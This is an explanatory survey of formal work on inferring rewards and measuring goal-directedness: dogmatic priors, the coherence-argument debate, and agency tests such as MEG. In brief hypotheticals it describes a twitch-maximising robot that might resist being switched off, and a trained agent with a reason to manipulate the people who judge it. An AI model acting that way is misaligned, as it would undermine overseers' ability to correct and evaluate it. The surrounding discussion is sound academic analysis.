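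Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, deliberately give the agent a pessimistic prior. The true rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. Suppose L is 100 and the agent expects 0.9 per step from familiar actions. An untried action that would otherwise bring 1 per step is worth less than the familiar ones if the agent gives it more than about a one in a thousand chance of bringing −100 per step instead. The agent leaves exploration to trusted mentors, who take control at random times that become rarer, and also whenever its expected return falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best mentor, and that its reward-maximising part never causes certain simply describable kinds of event before a mentor has caused them. The prior makes the agent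 avoid novelty but does not prescribe a policy in advance, because the mentors determine which actions become familiar.

### Equal shares of environments

A dogmatic prior shows that some belief makes a given policy optimal, but not how special that belief must be. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, answer that question for a simpler agent. The agent sees the current state, has no memory and never acts at random, so with n states and m actions it has mⁿ possible policies. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. An environment is a complete table of the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and the uniform prior weights all such tables equally.

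Suppose a robot moves between a dock and a yard and has a red and a green button. It gets a reward of 1 at the dock and 0 in the yard. Its best policy in each place is to press the button more likely to take it to the dock or keep it there. Under the uniform prior, red is the better button at the dock in half of all environments and, independently, the better button in the yard in half. Each of the four policies is therefore the only optimal one in a quarter of the environments. An observer who learns which policy is optimal can rule out three-quarters of the environments, which is two bits of information.

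The general proof relabels actions. If π is the only optimal policy in some environment and σ is any other policy, the proof swaps the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they choose differently. In the new environment, σ moves between states exactly as π did in the old one. The reward depends only on the states, so σ is now the only optimal policy. Repeating the swap restores the original environment, so the swap pairs environments one to one. It only rearranges entries in the table, so it does not change the volume of any set of environments. The set in which π is optimal therefore has the same volume as the set in which σ is. Ties do not affect this result, because two policies tie only where the probabilities satisfy an exact equation, and the set of such environments has zero volume.

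Each policy thus has a share of 1/mⁿ, so learning the optimal policy provides log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits about the environment. With ten states (n) and four actions (m), there are 1,048,576 policies, which gives 20 bits. Harwood and colleagues prove this for discounted rewards, for average rewards over unlimited time and, under a mild condition, for total rewards over a fixed number of steps. The prior need not be uniform, but relabelling the actions must leave it unchanged. A prior that includes the knowledge that brakes usually slow cars would change, so the shares may be unequal and n log₂ m is only an upper limit on the average information.

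It follows that someone who knows an agent's reward on states, but not what its actions do, cannot predict its policy at all. A theorist who can choose the environment can also make any memoryless policy the only optimal one without changing the reward. This includes the policy of the robot that changes place at every step, for which Ng and Russell's condition allows only constant rewards on states. If the robot believes that its buttons work the other way round at the dock, it has a reason to press the one that actually takes it to the yard. An agent that learns would discover this mistake the first time it pressed the button. A dogmatic agent doesn't discover its mistake, because it never does anything that would reveal it.

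The result holds only if the reward does not depend on the agent's actions. If the reward is 1 for the action that a policy prescribes and 0 for any other, that policy is optimal in every environment, so observing it reveals nothing about the world. Harwood and colleagues treat n log₂ m as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that an optimal agent needs, but make no claim about the model's form. For example, a robot that follows two fixed instructions carries the same two bits as one that stores and compares probabilities.

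An observer must know the reward to extract those bits. Suppose the robot always presses red, and the observer thinks the reward is equally likely to be at the dock or the yard. Then red is either the better button for reaching the dock from both places or the worse one from both. Half of the environments remain possible, so the observation provides one bit instead of two. To conclude anything more about what the robot believes, the observer must assume which place it is trying to reach.

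## Whether calling a system a utility maximiser says anything, 2017 to 2021

An observer inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour must assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Ng and Russell assumed the agent acts optimally, and Cao and colleagues assumed it chooses at random in a known way. But people also fail in systematic ways, such as by procrastinating, forgetting things and holding false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about a person's reward without knowing how rational the person is.

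### Three explanations of one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose Ann takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ann does in each kind of weather and 0 to the alternative. At least three pairs fit her policy.

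| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | She wants an umbrella only in the rain, and chooses perfectly |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | She wants an umbrella only when it is dry, and always chooses the worse option |
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing, and acts by reflex |

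A machine choosing on Ann's behalf would hand her the umbrella in the rain if it relied on the first pair, and hide it if it relied on the second. The third planner's choices don't depend on the reward function, so it fits her behaviour when paired with any reward function. Ann's behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any account of what she wants.

A cautious machine cannot avoid the problem either. If there are two options and rewards lie between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong option can give Ann 2 less reward than choosing the right one, and tossing a coin can give her 1 less on average. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and others proved in 2017 to show more generally that, whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

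Cao and colleagues could learn more by watching an agent in new environments because they assumed its planning method was known. Without that assumption, watching Ann in new environments does not help in the same way, since a perfect minimiser of −R behaves like a perfect maximiser of R in every environment (the two minus signs cancel). Engineers rely on this when they write a control problem as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. The choice does not change what the controller does, but anyone who wants to help Ann needs to know whether the number being optimised measures what she wants or what she wants to avoid.

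### Why the simplest pair is no better

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any pair that fits a person's policy π, including the true pair, applying the planner to the reward gives π. A few more lines of code then produce the perfect-maximiser pair, which consists of the reward R_π, which assigns 1 to each action π prescribes, and the planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The perfect-maximiser pair is therefore never much more complex than any other pair that fits. If the true pair takes 50,000 bits and the extra code takes 100, the perfect-maximiser pair takes at most 50,100. The same reasoning covers the other two pairs in the table.

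This puts all three close to the minimum length, but the true pair could be close to it too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming a proof, that it is not. A pair that people would accept as reasonable has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must divide each price into a part that reflects liking and a part that reflects bias, whereas the perfect-maximiser pair only has to include the price. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and an argument may change a person's mind about them. This suggests that a reasonable pair contains information that the behaviour does not.

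The argument depends on what counts as a small difference in length. Under a prior that halves the weight with every extra bit, a pair that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The difference in length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some languages the true pair would be the shortest of all. But an observer would have to know the true pair to choose such a language, just as a designer has to know the policy to build a dogmatic prior for it. The negated pair is especially hard to exclude. The same code turns (p, R) into (−p, −R) and back, so which pair is shorter may depend only on whether the language has a shorter word for "largest" or for "smallest".

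People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For example, an observer might assume that people seldom choose what they want least. This assumption rules out the second row of the table, which observation alone could not.

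### Shah and the twitching robot

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah applied the same freedom to a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence arguments, which say that a decision-maker who violates expected-utility theory can be led to give up valuable things for nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If this person starts with an apple and will pay a penny for each improvement, they can be led to trade it for a quince, then a pear, then an apple again, and end up three pence poorer.

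Some writers on AI safety reasoned that a highly capable system would avoid such losses, so it would maximise the expected value of some utility function. They inferred that the system would pursue a goal and acquire resources to achieve it. Shah objected to the last inference. Every deterministic policy maximises its own indicator utility function, including the policy of a robot that only twitches on the floor. Nobody can exploit the robot, but it pursues no goal in the ordinary sense. If coherence arguments exclude no behaviour, they cannot show that a capable system will behave dangerously.

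A robot that just twitches is different from a robot that tries to twitch as many times as possible. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down after every step. The robot that just twitches will twitch 100 times on average. If it first spent ten steps reinforcing its casing, and this cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, it would survive those steps with probability 0.90 and then twitch 1,000 times on average, which gives an overall average of about 904. A robot that tries to twitch as many times as possible would therefore reinforce its casing first, and might also resist attempts to switch it off, while the robot that just twitches would do neither.

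To make twitching optimal for the robot that just twitches, a utility function must give no points from the first step at which the robot departs from its policy. If the function instead gives a point for every step at which the robot follows its policy, reinforcing the casing raises the expected score from 100 to 904, because a robot that lasts longer has more steps at which to follow the policy.

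Shah thought that people would probably build systems that pursue goals, and he did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe. He thought the case for expecting such systems should rest on facts about designers and training instead of a theorem. He also expected that a system that explicitly represents its utility function would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

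*There are no coherence theorems* challenges the other half of the argument. It denies that any theorem shows that agents who do not maximise expected utility are liable to choose strategies worse than an available alternative. For example, someone may be unable to rank a job in Leeds against a job in Bristol, even if the Leeds job pays £100 more. No utility function can represent these preferences, because if the two jobs had the same utility, a small pay rise would decide between them. This person might swap the better-paid Leeds job for the Bristol job, then swap that for the Leeds job without the extra £100. They can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up.

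### Simple goals, pressure and preferences

Ronny Fernandez agreed with Shah that every behaviour maximises something, but argued that the useful question is whether treating a system as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching robot well. A program that models the world and searches for the action that maximises the robot's utility function is longer and predicts no better. But most people can predict a chess program's moves more easily by asking what would win than by working through its code.

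A count shows how much the word "simple" adds. Suppose a system can meet 1,000 situations and has two possible actions in each, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ utility functions have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, and in a given environment each of them can make at most one policy the only optimal one. At most one policy in 2⁹⁰⁰ is therefore the only optimum of so short a function. (Later measures of goal-directedness build on this idea.)

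Shah replied that ease of prediction depends partly on who is predicting. Several of his relatives find it easiest to treat a laptop as if it were pursuing goals, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Another participant pointed out that the test helps little with a proposed design. An observer would have to work out how the system behaves to find out whether the maximiser model predicts it best, and could then check directly whether it deceives people.

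Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah's argument concerns what is possible, whereas people worried about AI need to know what is likely. Coherence arguments could show that some behaviours are more common without ruling any out. She also argued that coherence depends on an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In one of her examples, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for no more than the first membership provided. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes agreeing to offers. But if it values money and gym access, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standard and has a reason to change.

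Grace compares two parked cars, each containing a couple. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other couple disagree about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably move once they agree.

An incoherent agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to coherent competitors. *Agency and Coherence* illustrates the last possibility with a population of replicators that have random reflexes. Some replicators change situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. This uses effort and achieves nothing, so selection works against them.

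Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it started, but less wasteful. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on giving about twelve, and unlikely to start preferring one exact sequence of trades. If so, pressure towards coherence usually makes an agent better at pursuing roughly the goals it already had, and seldom produces a robot that just twitches.

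It is unclear how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, an agent will correct itself only if it can detect the conflict, stands to lose enough to care, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Grace notes that humans still violate expected-utility theory after hundreds of thousands of years, and she does not conclude that advanced AI will pursue goals. In an exchange after her essay, she and Shah largely agreed that coherence arguments could explain how an agent with weak goals comes to have strong ones. The arguments do not show that an intelligent system must have any goals to begin with.

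Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied to Grace that nobody had yet explained what it means for a real system to be an expected-utility maximiser. Grace relied on preferences inside the agent, but she suggested that a preference is a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This describes behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again.

Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of a character in a video game, who dies when the points reach zero. Within the game, it may be possible to prove that more points are always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but an engineer could not design an artificial liver just by trying to maximise health points, because the concept doesn't describe cells or tissues. One reader answered that the points would still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted this, but thought that designing an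 artificial mind was more like designing a liver.

Grace's cars show that the same behaviour can have different causes, but they do not show how to identify a preference inside a machine. This is easy for the table-reading machine, because an engineer put a table of rewards there and can swap its entries, but nobody writes such a table into a system that learns its behaviour through training.

### States, moves and histories

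Another reply to Shah was that a utility function describes choices in every possible situation, including those that never arise, and that the same options appear in many different menus. Suppose an agent chooses from each pair of three options. Of the eight possible patterns of choice, six agree with some ranking of the options, and the other two are cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. With ten options there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, but only 3.6 million rankings. Only about one pattern in ten million agrees with a ranking, so the claim that an agent ranks its options seems to exclude almost every pattern.

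The calculation assumes that an apple is the same option whether the alternative is a pear or a quince. Someone can make any pattern of choices without contradiction by treating "an apple instead of a pear" and "an apple instead of a quince" as different outcomes, which philosophers call fine individuation. This is sometimes correct, though it can look like an excuse. In another of Grace's examples, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back home with less money, but the airline has not cheated anyone, because the traveller wanted the trip.

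Whether calling a system a utility maximiser is informative therefore depends on what the utility function assigns values to. Suppose an agent can be in state A, B or C, and at each step it can stay or move to either of the others. It always goes from A to B, B to C and C to A.

First suppose utility depends only on the state. Let W(A) be the value of being in A, including the discounted value of everything the agent can do from there, and define W(B) and W(C) similarly. If going round the cycle is the only optimal policy, moving from A to B must be better than staying, so W(B) > W(A). The other two moves require W(C) > W(B) and W(A) > W(C). Together these inequalities imply W(A) > W(A), which is impossible, so no utility function over the three states can specify the cycle, however far ahead the agent looks. A function that assigns all three states the same utility realises the cycle, along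 with every other policy.

Suppose instead that utility depends on the move, so that each move from A to B, B to C or C to A scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Going round is then the only optimal policy, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it earns 10. The agent would pay up to 1 for each move. A trader who charged it for going round would not be exploiting it, because the agent values the moves themselves, just as people who pay to ride a carousel value the ride.

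The agent has three possible choices in each of three states, which gives 27 policies that depend only on the current state.

| What the utility function scores | Policies, out of the 27, that it can make the only optimum |
|---|---|
| The state | 3: always go to A, always go to B, or always go to C |
| The move | All 27 |
| The whole history | All 27, and every deterministic policy that depends on the past |

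Shah was right that any deterministic behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Utility functions over states rule out many behaviours, as his critics correctly argued. But theorists can't just restrict utility to states, because someone who cares about keeping promises, for example, cares how a state came about as well as what it contains.

Later defenders of the coherence arguments gave a reason to expect systems that care about outcomes. Developers often train AI systems by grading the results of their actions, which penalises strategies that go round in circles. Suppose a trainer starts the agent in A and rewards it only if it is in C after ten steps. An agent that keeps moving from A to B to C and back to A will be in B and get nothing, while one that goes to C and stays there will get the reward. This is a good argument, but it depends on how developers train their systems,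 since a designer who rewarded each move round the circle would get an agent that keeps circling.

### Four things an agent might value

Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, sort utility functions by whether they score the agent's internal state, its actions, the state of the environment, its observations, or a combination of these. In their model, the agent's internal state determines its action, the action changes the state of the environment, and the agent then receives an observation that updates its internal state.

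| Utility function scores | Example | What the agent tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | A paperclip maximiser | Fill the world with paperclips |
| Observations | An agent that cares only what it sees | Build itself a perfect virtual reality |
| Internal states | An agent that cares only about being happy | Change its own internal state directly |
| Actions | An agent that cares only about twitching now | Twitch |

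The second and third agents would both count as wireheads in Tyler's sense, but they would interfere with different things. The fourth has a very short utility function, which gives 1 for twitching at the present step and ignores everything later, so it has no reason to reinforce its casing. A simple utility function therefore does not by itself make an agent seek resources or protect itself. The function must also give the agent a reason to care about the future.

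Xu and Hubinger argue that loops in behaviour can exclude some of these types. Suppose the whole environment is a single switch, and an agent that could leave it alone toggles it at every step. Utility over states of the environment cannot explain this, because "on" would have to be better than "off" and "off" better than "on". If an agent could keep its internal state unchanged but repeatedly goes through the same series of internal states, utility over internal states alone cannot explain its behaviour. If it repeats the same series of pairs of internal states and actions, utility over those pairs cannot explain its behaviour either. And an agent that ever takes two different actions, with the same actions available each time, cannot be maximising utility over actions alone, because the same action would be best every time.

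A reader objected that a utility function that is zero everywhere makes all these behaviours optimal. Xu and Hubinger had set such ties aside in a footnote because they have "measure 0", meaning that two utilities drawn at random from a continuous range are almost certain to differ. But the utility functions people find interesting are seldom random. For example, a paperclip maximiser gives the same score to "on" and "off" if the switch has no effect on paperclips, so it might toggle the switch forever. The discussion ended with the further assumption that no two courses of events have exactly the same utility, and an admission that simple functions over states of the world would probably not satisfy it. Without this assumption, a loop shows only that a type of utility function cannot specify the behaviour, though such a function may still realise it.

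The argument also requires the utility of a state to stay the same over time, apart from discounting, but Xu and Hubinger's general definition lets utility depend on the time step. If a function gives 1 for "on" at odd steps and for "off" at even steps, toggling at every step is the only optimal sequence for an agent that starts with the switch off. The time step then serves the same purpose as the alternating machine's extra bit.

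Xu and Hubinger accept that behaviour usually does not reveal a system's type. They imagine Alice, who cares about the state of the world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. An observer could also suppose that she cares only about her observations and intensely dislikes the observation of entering the simulation. This fits everything she does, but it needs a special clause for one observation, so the first description seems more natural. Comparing simplicity does not help with a thermostat. Each temperature reading produces exactly one internal state, so it is equally simple to describe the thermostat as valuing a reading or an internal state.

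The same ambiguity affects training. If trainers reward an agent for actions that people approve of, they may get an agent that values such actions, or one that values situations in which its actions win approval. The two can behave alike throughout training, but only the second has a reason to change the people who judge it. Xu and Hubinger suggest rewarding an agent for its reasoning as well as its actions, which would require much better tools for examining its internals.

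## Tests for whether a system pursues an objective, 2018 to 2026

Fernandez's proposal, to treat a system as a maximiser only when that is the most efficient way to predict it, resembles an older idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Dennett's terms, an observer can predict a system from its mechanism (the physical stance) or by asking what a rational agent with suitable beliefs and desires would do (the intentional stance). The physical stance suits a thrown stone, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground does not. From 2018, several researchers turned this idea, or alternatives to it, into tests that a system can fail.

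### Goal-seekers and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a utility function together with a tendency to choose the best action for it, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer lists possible devices and possible agents, gives each list half of the prior probability, and applies Bayes' rule:

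P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the agents on the list, and D is the same average over the devices.

For example, a robot passes twelve junctions with two exits each and always takes the exit on the shortest route to the kitchen. The observer treats four destinations as equally likely, and does the same for every error rate from 0 to 1. A robot heading for the kitchen then gets all twelve junctions right with probability 1/13, averaged over the error rates. G is therefore about 1/4 × 1/13 = 1/52, if the other destinations would often require the other exit.

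The devices on the observer's list react only to the colour of the junction, and for each colour they turn left with some unknown probability. The robot meets each of four colours three times and always turns the same way at a given colour. Three identical turns have an average probability of 1/4, so D is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.83. If all twelve junctions had the same colour and the robot always turned left, D would be 1/13 and the probability would drop to 0.2, because a simple reaction would explain the route better than a destination does.

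In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent on their list had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each device's move depended on the kind of cell in front of it and its previous move, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation of the path.

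| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent over a device by odds of more than 900 to 1. The slow path to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. Orseau and colleagues modelled the path that changes direction using agents that can switch goals. If the agents cannot switch, their figure rises to 92.1 and a device becomes the better explanation. A system can therefore pass this test without having a fixed objective, as long as it pursues one goal at a time and seldom changes it.

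The test also doesn't depend on how the system works inside. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that chooses moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device requires a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short, so Orseau and colleagues think the intentional stance suits it. The network would not be an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires an internal search. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device ("heat when the room is too cold") is about as simple as describing it by a goal ("keep the room near the set temperature").

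The result depends heavily on the lists of devices and goals. The circling triangle looks like a device partly because nobody included circling among the goals. An observer could avoid hand-picked lists by including every computable device and every computable utility function, with more weight on shorter descriptions. But a planner combined with a goal is a program, so it also appears among the devices. If the planner takes 300 bits to write, describing an agent as a device takes at most about 300 more bits than describing it as a planner with a goal, however long the observer watches.

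Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for slow computation to prevent this. But then everything may look like an agent, because the computation agents use for planning is not penalised. They suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals more heavily, such as by doubling the penalty for each bit, but the theory does not determine how large this penalty should be.

### Kosoy's score in bits

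The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy starts from how rarely a random policy would do as well as the observed one. A goal U gets credit for explaining a policy π only if this rarity exceeds the complexity of the goal:

score = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as π on U] − K(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which applies her approach to agents that are part of the physical world, defines an agent's intelligence relative to a chosen mixture of random policies.

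The system described earlier has 1,000 possible situations and two actions in each. In the first case, the random policy selects each action with probability 1/2 in every situation.

| Policy and proposed goal | Rarity in bits | Length of goal in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy with no pattern, and its indicator utility function | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| Any policy, and a utility of zero everywhere | 0 | 5 | −5 |
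| A good delivery robot, and "deliver the parcel quickly" | 400 | 60 | 340 |

Only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ maximises the indicator function, but a program for this function has to list the 1,000 prescribed actions, and its length cancels the credit for the policy's rarity. The delivery robot gets 340 bits because the description of its goal is much shorter than the list of actions needed to achieve it. The robot has to do better than nearly all random policies, but it does not have to be optimal.

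Coin tossing is a poor baseline. If a robot twitches in every situation, its indicator function might take only 20 bits to describe, yet a coin-tossing policy would match it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the robot would score 980. A reader of a summary of Kosoy's work raised a similar problem for people. If someone makes more choices than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the best explanation might be that they want to act exactly as their brain makes them act.

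*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* recommends simplicity priors, which amount to choosing the random policy by drawing a program, with shorter programs more likely. If a 20-bit program can twitch for ever, the draw produces it with probability about 2⁻²⁰, so the rarity falls to 20 bits and the score to about zero. The score is also about zero for any other computable policy and its indicator function, because adding a few lines to a program for either one gives a program for the other.

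Kosoy's later version also subtracts the description length of the agent's prior from the score. A dogmatic prior built to enforce a patternless policy must contain a description of that policy, so the subtraction again cancels the gain in score. Changing the programming language used to measure description length changes the score by at most a constant, though that constant may be large compared with the score of a simple system.

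*PreDCA*, an outline of one of Kosoy's plans for aligning AI, uses the same quantities to infer what an agent wants. Each extra bit in a goal's score doubles that goal's probability. If an agent maximises U perfectly, the goal −U scores zero, because every policy does at least as well on −U as the agent's does. This rules out the explanation that Ann wants the opposite of what she chooses, but only because the formula assumes that agents tend to succeed, which Armstrong and Mindermann would call a normative assumption.

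The correction for simplicity creates another difficulty, described in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's research programme. Programs that optimise explicitly can be very short, and may therefore get low scores. Suppose the rules of chess and the aim of winning take 2,000 bits to specify, and an exhaustive search takes another 300. A random draw then produces a perfect chess player with probability of at least about 2⁻²³⁰⁰, so no chess player's rarity can exceed about 2,300 bits. Subtracting the 2,000 bits for the goal and the rules leaves a score of at most about 300.

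An earlier version of the measure reduces this problem by counting computing time and memory as well as program length. If each doubling of the time adds one bit and the exhaustive search takes 2¹⁵⁰ steps, the searching program's total is 2,450 bits. A fast program that plays equally well could then score up to 450. However, the score depends on the weight chosen for time.

### Changing what the actions do

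*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. The researchers object to judging a system only by what it actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability

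0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3. Now the experimenters move the cheese, so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese changes to choosing left. It does the same if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes it slip three times out of four. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does just as well in the original set-up, but it continues to go right after either change.

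Further experiments can separate what the mouse values from what it uses as a means. Suppose experimenters make cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm using such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them. Their proof assumes that experimenters can make all the necessary changes, and that agents learn about the changes, respond optimally, and always break ties in the same way. People and animals meet these conditions only roughly.

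Under this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training of a reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the trained policy once training has stopped. This conflicts with the argument that AlphaGo's network is an agent because it has a short description in terms of winning, since the network would not learn new rules by itself.

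A trained policy can still adapt if it has a memory and its training prepared it for the change. A robot that has learned to try the other button when the first one fails will cope with swapped buttons, though perhaps not with a reversed motor. Whether the robot counts as an agent therefore depends on which changes the experimenters make and how it can find out about them.

The algorithm's result also depends on how the experimenters draw their model. The algorithm works only if they mark some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's rule for choosing, as "mechanisms" that they can vary between trials. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example when the model includes these variables but not when the model omits them, although both models describe essentially the same system. They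 also object that the algorithm gives only a yes-or-no result, when agency seems to come in degrees.

### How much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott and colleagues return to Dennett's idea and measure how much better an observer can predict a policy by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. These policies serve as predictions that assume nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. MEG is the advantage of the best of them over tossing a coin:

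MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ],

where π′ ranges over these predictions, a is the action taken in situation s, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the decisions. E averages over what the observed policy actually does.

A mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives an 80 per cent probability to going towards the cheese, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a 50 per cent probability scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

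A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as reasonable, because such a consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They note that a minus sign could mark policies that do worse than chance. Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged. A constant utility function gives zero, even though every policy maximises it, because the most random of these policies is a coin toss. MEG is also zero if the system cannot influence the outcome it supposedly pursues.

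When the observer does not know the goal, MEG is the highest value that any utility function in a chosen class gives. The choice of class determines whether the measure excludes any behaviour. The agent that always moves from A to B, B to C and C to A has an MEG of zero if utility depends only on the state and stays the same over time. Since the agent can reach every state from every other, such a utility function predicts the same probability of moving to a given state wherever the agent is now. The agent visits each state once per circuit, so the best such prediction is one-third for each. If utility can depend on the move, a utility function can make the circuit the only optimal policy, and the MEG is ln 3, or about 1.10, per move.

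Shah's argument that every behaviour maximises something also applies here if the candidate objectives can depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. The score can also be misleadingly low if an observer leaves out a variable that the system's objective depends on.

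MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on a grid of four rows and ten columns, in which an agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes the agent one square towards the cliff with probability 0.3. The agent receives 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the optimal policy's MEG at each size, both for the true reward and for the best utility function over states that a small neural network could find.

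| Squares in the goal | MEG, true reward | MEG, best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. The figures for the true reward mostly fit this explanation, but they rise slightly between three squares and four. The figures in the last column stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. The objective with the highest MEG is therefore not always the one a policy was designed to optimise. In the one-square case, the network's figure was lower than the true reward's. This can happen because the search may stop before it finds the best utility function, so its results are only lower bounds.

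In a second experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. With random actions one time in ten, MEG was only 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With random actions half the time, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9. MEG for the true reward probably fell so steeply because of the kind of mistakes the agents made as well as the number. The predictions assume that a competent agent seldom makes costly mistakes, but these agents were as likely to step towards the cliff as to make any other mistake.

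MEG does not reliably identify the time horizon of an objective. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's. This helps an evaluator who cannot wait a week, but a high MEG for tomorrow's state does not show whether the system pursues that state as an end or as a means to a later one.

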